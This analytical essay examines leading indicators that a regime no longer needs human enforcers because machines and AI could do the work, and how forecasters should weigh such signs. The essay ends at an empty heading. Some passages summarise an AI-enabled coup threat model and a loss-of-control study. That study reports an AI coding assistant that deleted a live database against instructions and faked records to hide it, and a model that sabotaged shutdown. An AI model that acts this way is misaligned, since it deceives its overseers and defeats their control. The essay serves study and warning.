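# Leading indicators that repression no longer needs human enforcers

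## Why rulers depend on human enforcers, and what it would mean not to

Repression is a state's use or threat of force, detention or surveillance against people who oppose it or might come to oppose it. Its enforcers are police officers, soldiers, paramilitaries, militia members and prison guards. No ruler can do this work alone, so every ruler has had to rely on people who can refuse, whether by disobeying an order, staying at home, deserting or changing sides. Drones, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) might remove that reliance. Nobody can observe whether a regime would survive refusal until its forces refuse, so forecasters have to work from signs, such as how many enforcers a state employs, how well it treats them, which machines it buys and how many people those machines need. To interpret these signs, they need to know what the dependence consists of and what its end would look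 like.

### The delegation problem and the guardianship dilemma

Secret police forces are small relative to the populations they watch. In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens calculated one internal security employee for every 10,000 people in Chad under Hissène Habré, about one Gestapo employee for every 2,000 people in Nazi Germany, and one Stasi officer for every 166 people in East Germany, a ratio she calls highly unusual. Such numbers are enough while opponents are few and scattered, but Svolik (2012) argued in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that police and internal security agencies lack the personnel, equipment and training to suppress an uprising of several tens of thousands of people. Against an uprising that large, soldiers are a ruler's last resort.

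Enforcers have interests of their own. *Preventive Repression* (2018) presents a formal model of rulers and their security agencies. In the model, agents who stop opponents from organising can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense, or turn to corruption, even in quiet times. In a crisis, an army can betray a ruler by staging a coup or by standing aside while an uprising succeeds. Paine (2022) argued in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because they might stand aside. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to fight for the incumbent unless the opposition threatens the whole elite, including them.

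The weapons and privileges that let soldiers crush unrest also let them remove the ruler. Tunisia's presidents Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali limited this danger by keeping the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. The army never overthrew them, but when protests overwhelmed the police, its chief of staff defied orders to help, and Ben Ali fled in January 2011. Cuban governments after 1933 instead relied heavily on the army to keep order, which gave the army power over them. When President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill expanding the army's role in 1936, its chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista, got Congress to remove him. Svolik concluded that soldiers' leverage grows with the ruler's need for them. When that need falls between the Tunisian and Cuban extremes, the ruler and the army bargain under the threat of a coup.

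The dilemma is less absolute than it sounds. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, built a model in which a ruler gives a general military resources *m*. The general can stay loyal and receive a benefit *b*, or attempt a coup at cost *c* and receive 1, the full value of ruling. Either way, the general must then defeat a threat of size *T* from outside the government, foreign or domestic, or end up with nothing. Write *p(m, 1)* for the chance of beating the ruler's own defences, which have size 1, and *p(m, T)* for the chance of beating the threat. A coup pays only if

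[*p(m, 1)* − *b*] × *p(m, T)* > *c*.

For a general of standard competence, the chance of beating an opponent of size *n* is *m*/(*m* + *n*). If, for example, *m* = 2, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, the left side is about 0.24 against a threat of size 1, and the general gains from a coup. Against a threat of size 10 it is about 0.06, and the general stays loyal because he would gain little by seizing a government that is about to fall to someone else. McMahon and Slantchev concluded that danger comes chiefly from uncertainty, when the ruler arms the general against a large threat but the general knows that the threat is small.

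The calculation depends on the general having something to gain, and a machine has no *b* or *c*. If a ruler could command machines directly, with no one in between who could take the general's place, there would be no one to commit either of the betrayals Paine describes.

Rulers have so far had to manage the problem through how they organise their security forces, which involves a trade-off. Coup-proofing, or stopping the security forces from seizing power, requires several rival forces that recruit from favoured groups, while controlling popular unrest requires a single force that recruits broadly. Greitens argued that no autocrat can maximise both protections, and that the choice affects how much violence follows. Fragmented forces collect poorer intelligence and have incentives to escalate, while unified ones can rely more on surveillance and on stopping selected opponents early.

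### Which tasks need bodies on the spot

Repression is a chain of tasks, and machines do not bear on them equally.

| Task | Physical presence needed | What machines can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Little | Most of the labour of patrolling and viewing footage |
| Identifying | Little | Matching a face or a phone to a record the state already holds |
| Deciding whom to target | None | Ranking and flagging people; officials may still review the list |
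| Dispersing crowds | Yes, by people or machines | Applying force from the air or from a vehicle |
| Arresting | Yes, at close quarters | Following or immobilising a suspect; searching and removing the person is harder |
| Detaining | Yes, around the clock | Locks, cameras and alarms that reduce the number of guards |
| Holding ground | Yes, for days or weeks | Watching an area and keeping people out; clearing buildings and running checkpoints is harder |

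*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) gives examples from China and the United States that fit this pattern. Camera networks with AI software let a police department monitor a large area without paying officers to watch thousands of hours of video. Chinese police robots scan public places for wanted people and follow anyone who matches until an officer arrives to make the arrest. Other models knock suspects over or fire a net.

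Refusal has mattered most among the enforcers who face crowds. A soldier at a barricade may have to decide whether to shoot a neighbour, which an officer watching camera footage rarely has to do. A state can automate nearly all of its surveillance and still fall if the soldiers at the barricade go home. Surveillance can also stop the crowd from forming, and Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest where public safety agencies have acquired AI surveillance. This makes a regime less likely to need its soldiers, but it still depends on their obedience if a crowd does form.

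### What dispensability means

Dispensability means that a regime could put down mass unrest even if most of its enforcers refused to act. "Mass unrest" means crowds too large for the police to handle alone. "Most" means any majority, whichever units it includes, so no single unit can decide the outcome by refusing. "Could" refers to capacity, so a regime might keep employing its enforcers for years after it is able to do without them.

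Three weaker conditions are easy to confuse with no longer needing human enforcers, and a hypothetical example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a regime employs 200,000 enforcers, and putting down an uprising takes the work of 150,000. If 60 per cent of the regime's enforcers refuse, 80,000 remain.

Machines may only assist enforcers. If better cameras, radios and vehicles make each enforcer a quarter more effective, the remaining 80,000 do the work of 100,000, which is still too few, and the regime loses. Such machines are complements to enforcers. They make each enforcer more useful, and may lead a regime to hire more of them. Assistance could in principle become strong enough to make the missing enforcers dispensable, but in this example it would have to make each remaining enforcer nearly 1.9 times as effective.

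Machines may also replace some enforcers, which is substitution. Suppose they take over the work of 50,000 people and the regime cuts its force by a quarter, to 150,000. If 60 per cent of those people refuse, the remaining 60,000 and the machines together do the work of 110,000. The regime still loses, even though it employs fewer people and every machine has kept running.

A small loyal group with machines may also be able to do the work of a large force. For example, machines might give a guard of 10,000 the strength of 150,000 ordinary enforcers. The regime would then survive if the other 190,000 enforcers refused to serve, but not if the guard refused. If enforcers were dispensable, it would survive even if the guard refused too, because whoever remained could run the machines.

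A small loyal force could change politics well before machines replace enforcers in general, partly because a ruler can find 10,000 people who share the regime's fate far more easily than 200,000. Rulers have long filled sensitive posts with such people, as Saddam Hussein did with men from his home region of Tikrit and the Assads did with members of Syria's Alawi minority. Svolik noted that Alawi officers had an incentive to fight hard for a regime whose fall might bring down their whole community. With a small force, ordinary conscripts and constables, whose sympathies lie closest to the crowd's, could also no longer block repression by refusing orders.

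Iran shows how far a regime can reduce its dependence on the army using people alone. According to an analysis from INSS, an Israeli security institute, the Pasdaran, or Revolutionary Guards, had 125,000 personnel against the regular army's 400,000, but could protect the regime because they broke the army's monopoly on coercion. The regime kept both forces, according to the same analysis, because without the army the Pasdaran would become the coup threat. A small force with powerful machines would make that threat worse, since its members would be fewer, better armed and harder to replace. The ruler would still face the guardianship dilemma, but with far fewer people, perhaps including the operators and technicians who keep the machines running. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has raised a related concern, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies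 must protect themselves from their own AI*: with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

### The case that AI could end the dependence

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They observe that even dictators rely on others, and that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. They then suppose AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers entirely. In April 2025 they wrote that this was far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. A leader with such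 systems would no longer need anyone's allegiance. The army would not have to consist entirely of machines, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Once in power, the leader could replace even the supporters who had helped.

The step most open to doubt is from capable machines to machines loyal to one person. Forethought does not treat this step as automatic and expects pressure for military AI to follow the law, but it gives three reasons that pressure might fail. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces and can demand obedience on that basis. Engineers may struggle to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. And in a war or an emergency, governments may deploy systems before vetting them properly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a shorter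 version of the argument, in which a dictator cements their rule by building an army and police force of drones and robots to suppress uprisings.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a plot. In its account, security forces tie a government to its population in two ways. If a government harms the groups it recruits from, its forces may overthrow it or let others do so, and individual units and officers can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both ties, whether states adopt it because rivals are doing so, because machines are cheaper than officials, or because leaders want tighter control. A government could therefore gradually stop needing human enforcers through ordinary procurement, and forecasters might never see evidence of intent.

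*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research suggesting that governments extended the vote partly because they needed large numbers of willing soldiers. It argues that a partly or fully automated military would weaken that reason to share power.

Tokson's central point is that automation reduces the number of people a commander has to persuade. An automated police force needs fewer officers, so fewer people have to agree before someone can monopolise force in a given area, and in the extreme case only one person has to. Tokson adds that machines do not become whistleblowers or hesitate out of shame, as a South Korean soldier did in December 2024 when an opposition spokeswoman seized his rifle during the martial law crisis.

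These arguments all concern what sufficiently capable machines would make possible. None includes an example of a regime that has already put down a mass uprising after most of its enforcers refused. The arguments hold if machines can do the tasks that involve facing crowds and the ruler can control the machines. The two main objections concern what information the machines would have and whose orders they would carry out.

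### Distorted data

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI cannot give autocrats reliable knowledge of who threatens them. People who fear the state hide their views, use coded language and change their habits once they learn what the system tracks. Local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. A model trained on this data therefore learns misleading patterns along with accurate ones.

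False alarms are an even bigger problem when real threats are rare. Suppose a system is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Police create new grievances if they act on every flag, but having analysts check each one creates a backlog that removes the advantage of speed. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real opponents. Better models can reduce these errors, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power removes the trade-off. They also point to Iran, where AI street cameras did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

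This objection is strong against the idea of a state that predicts and prevents all dissent, but weaker against the idea that rulers could do without human enforcers. Human informants and secret police work with the same frightened population and the same dishonest reports, so a ruler who replaces them with software would not necessarily know less. More importantly, putting down an uprising takes little prediction. The crowd is already in the street, and a regime willing to fire on everyone there does not need to know who each person is. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of people whose images the state already holds, which would help with arrests afterwards. If anything, their argument suggests that a machine force with poor intelligence would be indiscriminate. The Iranian case is better evidence that, at the start of 2026, a regime with extensive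 surveillance still needed large numbers of armed people to survive.

### Obedience without loyalty

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, contends that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because outsiders can hack it and the state cannot control it with the threat of prison or appeals to honour and sacrifice, which usually keep people obedient. In Veitch's view, any "machine loyalty" that engineers build in is only simulated.

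Rulers use threats and honours because enforcers have wills of their own. A machine that reliably carries out commands requires neither, so the remaining concern is reliability, which matters more for some machines than others. A person aims and fires a remote-controlled weapon from a distance, so unpredictable software is less of a danger, but the operator can refuse. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a person approving each use, which removes that operator but leaves the ruler more exposed to software faults. Kulveit and colleagues also make their argument conditional on reliability, writing that AI systems form no independent power base "if successfully controlled".

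Hacking is a more serious difficulty. Forethought agrees with Veitch on this and lists hacking as a route to a coup. If one developer's AI designs most of a country's military systems, they may share the same flaws, and an attacker who finds a few of them could disable some machines and turn the rest on the government. Human forces seldom fail this way. Soldiers refuse for their own reasons, and a commander may see morale slipping beforehand, whereas a machine force could be captured within hours. Ordinary citizens would gain little from that, because whoever captured the machines would be no more constrained by soldiers' consciences than the previous ruler was. A ruler who fears such an attack also has a good reason to keep human units in reserve, so a regime could stop needing human enforcers without employing fewer of them.

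Developers could also build machines that refuse to take part in repression. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes, compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and directs it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when Anthropic asks. Forethought suggests a possible stricter rule for weapons, under which fully autonomous systems would never fire on a country's own citizens and only human soldiers could act against a domestic insurrection. It concedes that a powerful leader might remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power. A ruler who controls how the machines are trained could leave out the safeguards from the start.

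## What makes an indicator early, and how far it should move a forecast

An indicator can appear before, during or after the change it signals. When a river floods a town, heavy rain in the hills is a leading indicator because it falls a day or two before the flood. Water coming over the bank is a coincident indicator, and a jump in insurance claims is a lagging one. The claims confirm that there was a flood, but they come too late to help residents prepare. Heavy rain gives residents time to prepare, but most heavy rain doesn't cause a flood.

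It is hard to date when a regime stops needing human enforcers, because only a mass refusal by enforcers would reveal it, and that might come years later or never. Coincident indicators will therefore be scarce. Large layoffs of enforcers could be a lagging indicator, even though they sound like an early warning, since a regime might keep enforcers it no longer needs. Purchases and trials of machines come earlier, but many of them will never make enforcers dispensable.

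### Four properties that decide an indicator's worth

Lead time is the time between an indicator's appearance and the change it signals. Forecasters can use only part of it, because information takes time to reach them. If a regime buys machines three years before it can rely on them, and the purchase appears in published accounts after 18 months, forecasters have 18 months of warning left. Forecasts also tend to be less accurate at longer lead times. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) classified more than 80 per cent of cases correctly two years ahead but only 75 per cent four years ahead.

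A sign's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the sign is if the change is coming than if it is not. A sign with a ratio of 1 carries no information, however dramatic it looks. Footage of an armed police robot is weak evidence if dozens of police forces with no prospect of replacing their officers own the same model.

An indicator also has to be visible to outsiders. Anyone can see parades, public tenders and machines on the street, but soldiers' morale and the rules on who may order a machine to fire are hard to observe from abroad, even when nobody is trying to hide them.

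A regime may hide a sign or fake it. A ruler who wants to deter protesters, or to weaken the security forces' bargaining position over pay, gains by appearing to need enforcers less than he does. One who fears how soldiers would react to being replaced gains by hiding the machines. Either deception pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Suppose a sign appears in 60 per cent of regimes where the change is coming and 10 per cent of the rest, a ratio of 6. If half the regimes that would have shown the sign hide it, the ratio falls to 3. If bluffing instead raises the rate among the rest to 30 per cent, the ratio falls to 2. Expensive signs are harder to fake. Any government can put a robot in a parade, but few would pay for years of spare parts and technicians to keep up a bluff.

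### How far one sign should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it will not. A probability of 2 per cent is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives a regime a 2 per cent chance of no longer needing human enforcers within some fixed period. The regime then stations armed robots with its riot police, which 60 per cent of regimes on that path would do, and 10 per cent of others. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds rise from 1:49 to 6:49, a probability of about 11 per cent. If the regime had only bought camera drones, as 90 per cent of regimes on that path and 60 per cent of others would, the ratio would be 1.5 and the probability would rise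 only to about 3 per cent.

Counting cases makes the reason clearer. Of 1,000 such regimes, 20 would be on the path to dispensability and 980 would not.

| Illustrative figures | Armed robots with riot police | Purchase of camera drones |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio when the sign is present | 6 | 1.5 |
| Regimes on the path that show the sign | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Other regimes that show the sign | 98 of 980 | 588 of 980 |
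| Probability if the sign is present | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| Probability if the sign is absent | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The drone purchases identify more of the regimes on the path, but they produce 588 false alarms along with those 18 correct ones. Even the robots, a fairly good sign, give about eight false alarms for every correct one, because regimes not on the path outnumber the others by 49 to 1. To raise a 2 per cent prior to an even chance, a single sign would need a likelihood ratio of 49. A sign that appeared in 98 per cent of the regimes on the path and only 2 per cent of the rest would have that ratio.

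As the last row of the table shows, a regime that has not even bought camera drones is less likely to be on the path to repression without human enforcers than one that merely has not given its riot police armed robots. Forecasters can use the absence of common, early purchases to rule regimes out, even though the purchases themselves are poor grounds for alarm.

A sign that is usually wrong can still justify action if the possible harm is large enough. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) argues that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make that risk a national security priority. By that standard, a rise in probability from 2 to 11 per cent would matter a great deal. It would justify studying the regime more closely, but not announcing that the regime no longer needed its soldiers.

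### Working backwards from the feared outcome

Intelligence agencies have long had to watch for events with few or no precedents. In the early Cold War, American analysts developed a practice called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of military equipment. An analyst starts from the feared outcome, works out what would have to happen first, and lists the signs that an outsider could observe at each step. The agency then uses the list to decide what information to collect.

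The practice separates an indicator, which is something that might happen and would be worth noticing, from an indication, which is evidence that it has happened. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly match them to two questions: "What should we watch for?" and "What are we seeing happen?" Writing the list in advance makes it harder for analysts to decide, after a startling event, that it was the sign they had been waiting for. Applied to repression without human enforcers, the start of such a list might look like this:

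| Step that would have to come first | Possible indicator | What would count as an indication |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can disperse crowds and hold ground | Security forces test armed machines against mock crowds | Dated footage or contract documents from a test |
| A few people can run many machines | Crews shrink while the number of machines grows | Crew sizes from an exercise or a deployment |
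| The ruler can command the machines directly | Control moves from regional units to the ruler's office | A decree, or testimony from a defector |
| The machines work in real unrest | Machines clear a protest with few enforcers nearby | Verified footage from several protests |

A list of necessary steps can fill up with signs whose absence is reassuring but whose presence is weak evidence. A step that has to come first will appear in nearly every true case, but it may also be common elsewhere, as the camera drones were in the example above. To find out which signs distinguish true cases, an analyst also has to ask how often each one appears in regimes that are not heading toward the feared outcome.

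In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applied the practice to loss of control over AI, meaning a state in which human operators can no longer prevent or reverse what an AI system does. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, who wrote the institute's study, drew on four closed-door discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, as well as interviews and two crisis simulations. They chose seven indicators and then looked for indications of each: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals the designers did not intend, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

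Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found signs of all seven indicators. One came from a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the deletion. Another came from experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

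They also proposed a scale of warning levels. At level 0 there are no indications, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. They declined to say which level applied in 2026. They warned that by level 4 the systems might already be in use at scale, and that control might be lost in ways nobody had thought to list.

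The scale gives officials and engineers a common vocabulary, but it measures how widespread the evidence is and does not assign a probability to any level. Double counting can also inflate a case's level. One mark of level 4 is the convergence of three or more indicators in a single case, and the paper classed the database incident as deception, self-preservation and scheming, which are three labels for one event rather than three pieces of evidence. A watch list for repression could make the same mistake if it counted one robot deployment as a purchase, a trial and a change in police tactics.

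### Finding the milestones that unlock others

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose which steps on a list deserve the most attention, a question that indications and warning does not settle. The method is named after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone designed it to anticipate major advances in AI, but it could fit other changes that depend on a series of technical achievements.

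The method begins with interviews or surveys to collect milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people about what they know firsthand. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into the route to human-level AI, but can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and overcoming each limit is a milestone. For a study of voter manipulation, they would start with people who run online political campaigns. For repression, the equivalent would be asking riot-police commanders and drone operators which jobs machines still cannot do.

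The experts then draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from milestone A to milestone B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, because progress there could open up several others at once, and for bottlenecks, which must be passed to reach something important. Either kind can serve as a canary. In repression, the tasks that are hardest to automate, such as clearing buildings and removing people from a crowd, are plausible bottlenecks. Steady progress on those tasks would deserve more attention than another improvement in cameras.

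To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone mapped the links between the limitations that 25 experts had named in earlier interviews about human-level AI. They suggested flexible memory as one canary because they expected it to help machines learn continuously and revise what they had already learned. They drew the map themselves, without the expert group that the method calls for, and described it as far from definitive.

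The graphs can be no more accurate than the experts' beliefs about cause and effect, and new research can add arrows that turn an unremarkable milestone into a canary. Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low bar for what counts as a canary, because they think it better to watch a few milestones that come to nothing than to miss an important one. They also concede that the method assumes a delay between one milestone and the next. If the last bottleneck is overcome and the milestones that depend on it follow within months, even a correct warning will leave little time to respond.

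### What forecasts of instability and coups have achieved

Forecasters of political crises can test their indicators against decades of past cases, and their record is the best available guide to what indicators of this kind can do. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues built their model for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. They counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, collapses of democracy and mass killings by governments. An episode began in about 1.9 per cent of country-years (one country observed for one year).

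To study such rare events, the researchers borrowed a design from medicine, matching each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three countries from the same region and period that had stayed stable. They compared conditions two years before each outbreak. After testing many variables, they kept four: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state discrimination against minorities. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times higher in partial democracies with bitter factional politics than in full autocracies. Ethnic diversity, inequality and oil exports added nothing significant once the model included these four variables.

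The researchers then asked how well an analyst would have forecast outbreaks from 1995 to 2004 by re-estimating the model each year from earlier data only and flagging the riskiest fifth of countries. Of the 21 outbreaks in those years, 18 occurred in flagged countries, but another 233 flagged country-years were not followed by an outbreak. The flag appeared before 86 per cent of outbreaks and in 19 per cent of stable country-years, which gives a real likelihood ratio of about 4.5 to compare with the invented ones. A flag raised the probability of an outbreak from 1.7 per cent to about 7 per cent, so roughly 13 of every 14 flags were false alarms. The absence of a flag was more decisive, since only 3 of the 995 unflagged country-years led to an outbreak.

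How well the model appears to predict outbreaks depends heavily on the sample. In the matched sample, 87 per cent of the cases in the riskiest tenth led to an outbreak. Worldwide from 1995 to 2004, the riskiest tenth contained 14 outbreaks in roughly 125 country-years, or about 11 per cent. The gap arises mainly because outbreaks made up a quarter of the matched sample but fewer than one in 50 country-years worldwide. Anyone who draws up indicators from a few well-known crises and a few calm cases risks the same false confidence.

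*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) retested the model and found that its predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the period its creators had used to validate it, and that it performed relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, did not fully account for the decline. The paper concluded that the causes of instability change over time. The original test was also not completely blind, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen their four variables using data that ran to 2003.

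One current successor is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) developed with Uppsala University. It uses machine learning to issue new forecasts every month. According to PRIO's *VIEWS* project page, the system estimates deaths in conflicts involving states one to 36 months ahead, for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares 55 kilometres across. For 2026 it projected the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. All of them already had armed conflicts, and it is easier to predict how a war will continue than to foresee the start of one.

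Another current tool, in the World Resources Institute's *Conflict Forecast* (2024), predicts, 12 months ahead, conflicts that kill at least ten people. Half of its conflict predictions are false positives. That is a far lower share than the instability model's, but the task is easier because the threshold is low and conflicts already under way count.

Forecasts of rarer events still produce low probabilities. The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, looks for countries that resemble others in the two years before mass killing began there. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that the project's December 2025 assessment ranked India highest among countries without large-scale violence already in progress, with an estimated risk of 7.5 per cent through the end of 2026.

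Coups are more common, which makes them easier to forecast. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) reports coup activity in roughly 8 per cent of countries in a given year. At that base rate, an indicator as strong as the instability model's flag would raise the probability to about 28 per cent. Forecasters can also learn from the 1,161 coups, attempts and conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026 listed in the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*.

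Even so, coup models are better at identifying vulnerable countries than at predicting when a coup will happen. The London School of Economics' *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by four master's students, covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Military influence in government was by far the strongest predictor. The students' models identified high risk in Burkina Faso but gave no warning of the attacks on government buildings in Washington in 2021 and Brasília in 2023. A change in a country's estimated risk was sometimes more informative than its level. Haiti's estimated probability in 2024 was fairly low, at 0.3, but well above its usual level, and weeks later the country had what the students count as a coup.

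Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* reports what its forecasting model would have estimated for Turkey before the attempted coup in 2016. Turkey's estimated risk rose sharply that year, but it still ranked only 26th of 161 countries. Watching for sudden changes in risk might have alerted an analyst to Turkey, which a list of the top 25 countries would have left out.

### Why a transition with no past case is different

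Forecasters cannot test indicators of dispensability as they test indicators of coups, because dispensability has no known precedent. Goldstone and colleagues could measure how often their flag preceded an outbreak because they had outbreaks to count. A forecaster can argue that armed robots would appear in 60 per cent of true cases of dispensability, but has no cases against which to check that figure.

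The base rate is just as hard to pin down. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* trials, its rate is probably below 3/*n*. Repression without human enforcers did not occur in the roughly 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, so the rule puts the ceiling at 0.04 per cent a year. That ceiling is nearly worthless for the 2020s and 2030s, because no ruler in the earlier period had machines that could have replaced soldiers. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), a paper on a system that combines human and machine forecasts, says that statistical models work well where history supplies enough data, but badly for rare events or when conditions have changed in ways the data do not reflect.

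Forecasters can still measure how common a sign is in regimes where the change is not coming, and this limits how far the sign should move a forecast. Suppose 40 of 100 states station armed robots with their police and, on other evidence, none is close to doing without human enforcers. Even if the sign appeared in every true case, its likelihood ratio would be 100 divided by 40, or 2.5, which would raise a 2 per cent prior to only about 5 per cent. This cap would be too low if some of those 40 states were in fact close to doing so.

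Soldiers have refused orders and staged coups many times, and armies have adopted new machines before, so researchers can test claims about these parts of the transition separately. They can also publish forecasts of intermediate steps, such as a police force clearing a large protest mainly with machines, and score them as the dates pass. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a similar trial for their canaries. Accurate forecasts would make the rest of the causal chain more credible, but they could not show that a regime would survive if most of its enforcers refused orders.

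Forecasters have to estimate the remaining numbers by judgement, and they should use ranges. In the armed-robot example, suppose the share of true cases that show the sign is between 30 and 90 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, the final probability is between about 6 and 16 per cent. If instead the prior is between 0.5 and 5 per cent, the final probability is between about 3 and 24 per cent. Two forecasters who agree on how strongly the robots count as evidence could therefore differ by a factor of eight because they began with different views of how likely the transition was.

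## Police and paramilitary headcounts read against purchases of machines

A state that was replacing its enforcers would presumably end up with fewer people and more machines. Outsiders can in principle count both, so staffing figures and purchase records are an obvious place to start. But a change in either one alone is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Police forces shrink when budgets tighten, birth rates fall or other jobs pay better, and they grow when crime rises or a minister has promised more officers. Governments with no plans to replace their police also buy drones and cameras, because they are cheap and useful.

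### Four combinations

Taken together, the two series narrow the possibilities.

| | Machine purchases rising | Machine purchases flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Headcount falling** | Machines may be replacing enforcers, or surveillance may be reducing the need for force. A labour shortage may also have prompted the purchases. | Budget cuts, an ageing population, unfilled posts or outsourcing. Machines explain little. |
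| **Headcount rising** | Machines are probably complements, or the state is expanding everything at once. | The regime relies on people and seems to expect to go on doing so. |

A falling headcount combined with rising machine purchases deserves the most attention, although it has several innocent explanations. Flat purchases suggest that a regime still needs human enforcers, unless the army already owns suitable machines or a state factory builds them without a published contract. A rising headcount is weaker evidence of this need, because a regime might keep hiring enforcers it doesn't need, if only to provide jobs.

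Headcounts also change more slowly than machine purchases. A department can buy machines within a budget year, but most forces shrink only by not replacing people who leave. Zenz (2018), in *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, assumed that 3 per cent of police in one Chinese region left each year. At that rate, a force that stopped hiring would take more than seven years to shrink by a fifth. Total headcount is therefore a lagging indicator. Recruitment is an earlier one, because a department can cut its next intake as soon as it believes the machines work.

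### Replacing enforcers or needing less force

A regime can come to employ fewer enforcers by two quite different routes. Machines may do the enforcers' work, or surveillance may stop protests from forming, so that there is less work to do. A simple formula separates them:

*N* = (*W* − *M*) / *a*.

*N* is the number of enforcers a regime needs. *W* is the work repression requires, measured as the number of unaided enforcers needed to do it. *M* is the part of *W* that machines do on their own, and *a* is the factor by which machines multiply each remaining enforcer's work. Replacing enforcers with machines raises *M*, while successful surveillance lowers *W*. Either change reduces *N* and may follow a large purchase of equipment.

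Whether machines can replace enforcers or only reduce their routine work matters once a crowd has formed. Suppose a regime employs 100,000 enforcers for routine work and would need 150,000 to suppress an uprising. It buys machines and cuts its force to 70,000. If the machines can do the work of the 30,000 people they replaced, including against a crowd, the regime is 50,000 short in an uprising. If they only provide surveillance that reduces routine work, it is 80,000 short.

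| Illustrative figures | Before the purchase | Machines do the work | Surveillance prevents protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcers employed | 100,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Work machines can do in an uprising | 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total capacity in an uprising | 100,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Capacity if 60 per cent of enforcers refuse | 40,000 | 58,000 | 28,000 |

The staffing figures in the last two columns are identical, and the spending might be too. Yet the regime that relied on prevention would be weaker in an uprising than before it bought any machines, and it is counting on an uprising not happening. Machines have made the other regime less vulnerable to enforcers refusing orders, but it is still far from safe.

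To judge whether machines are replacing enforcers, a forecaster has to know which posts were cut and what the machines can do. Cuts to riot units after a purchase of machines that can disperse crowds would be much stronger evidence of replacement than cuts to patrols after a purchase of cameras. Those patrol cuts could happen either way, and they reveal little about whether crowd control still needs people.

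### Facial recognition and police hiring in China

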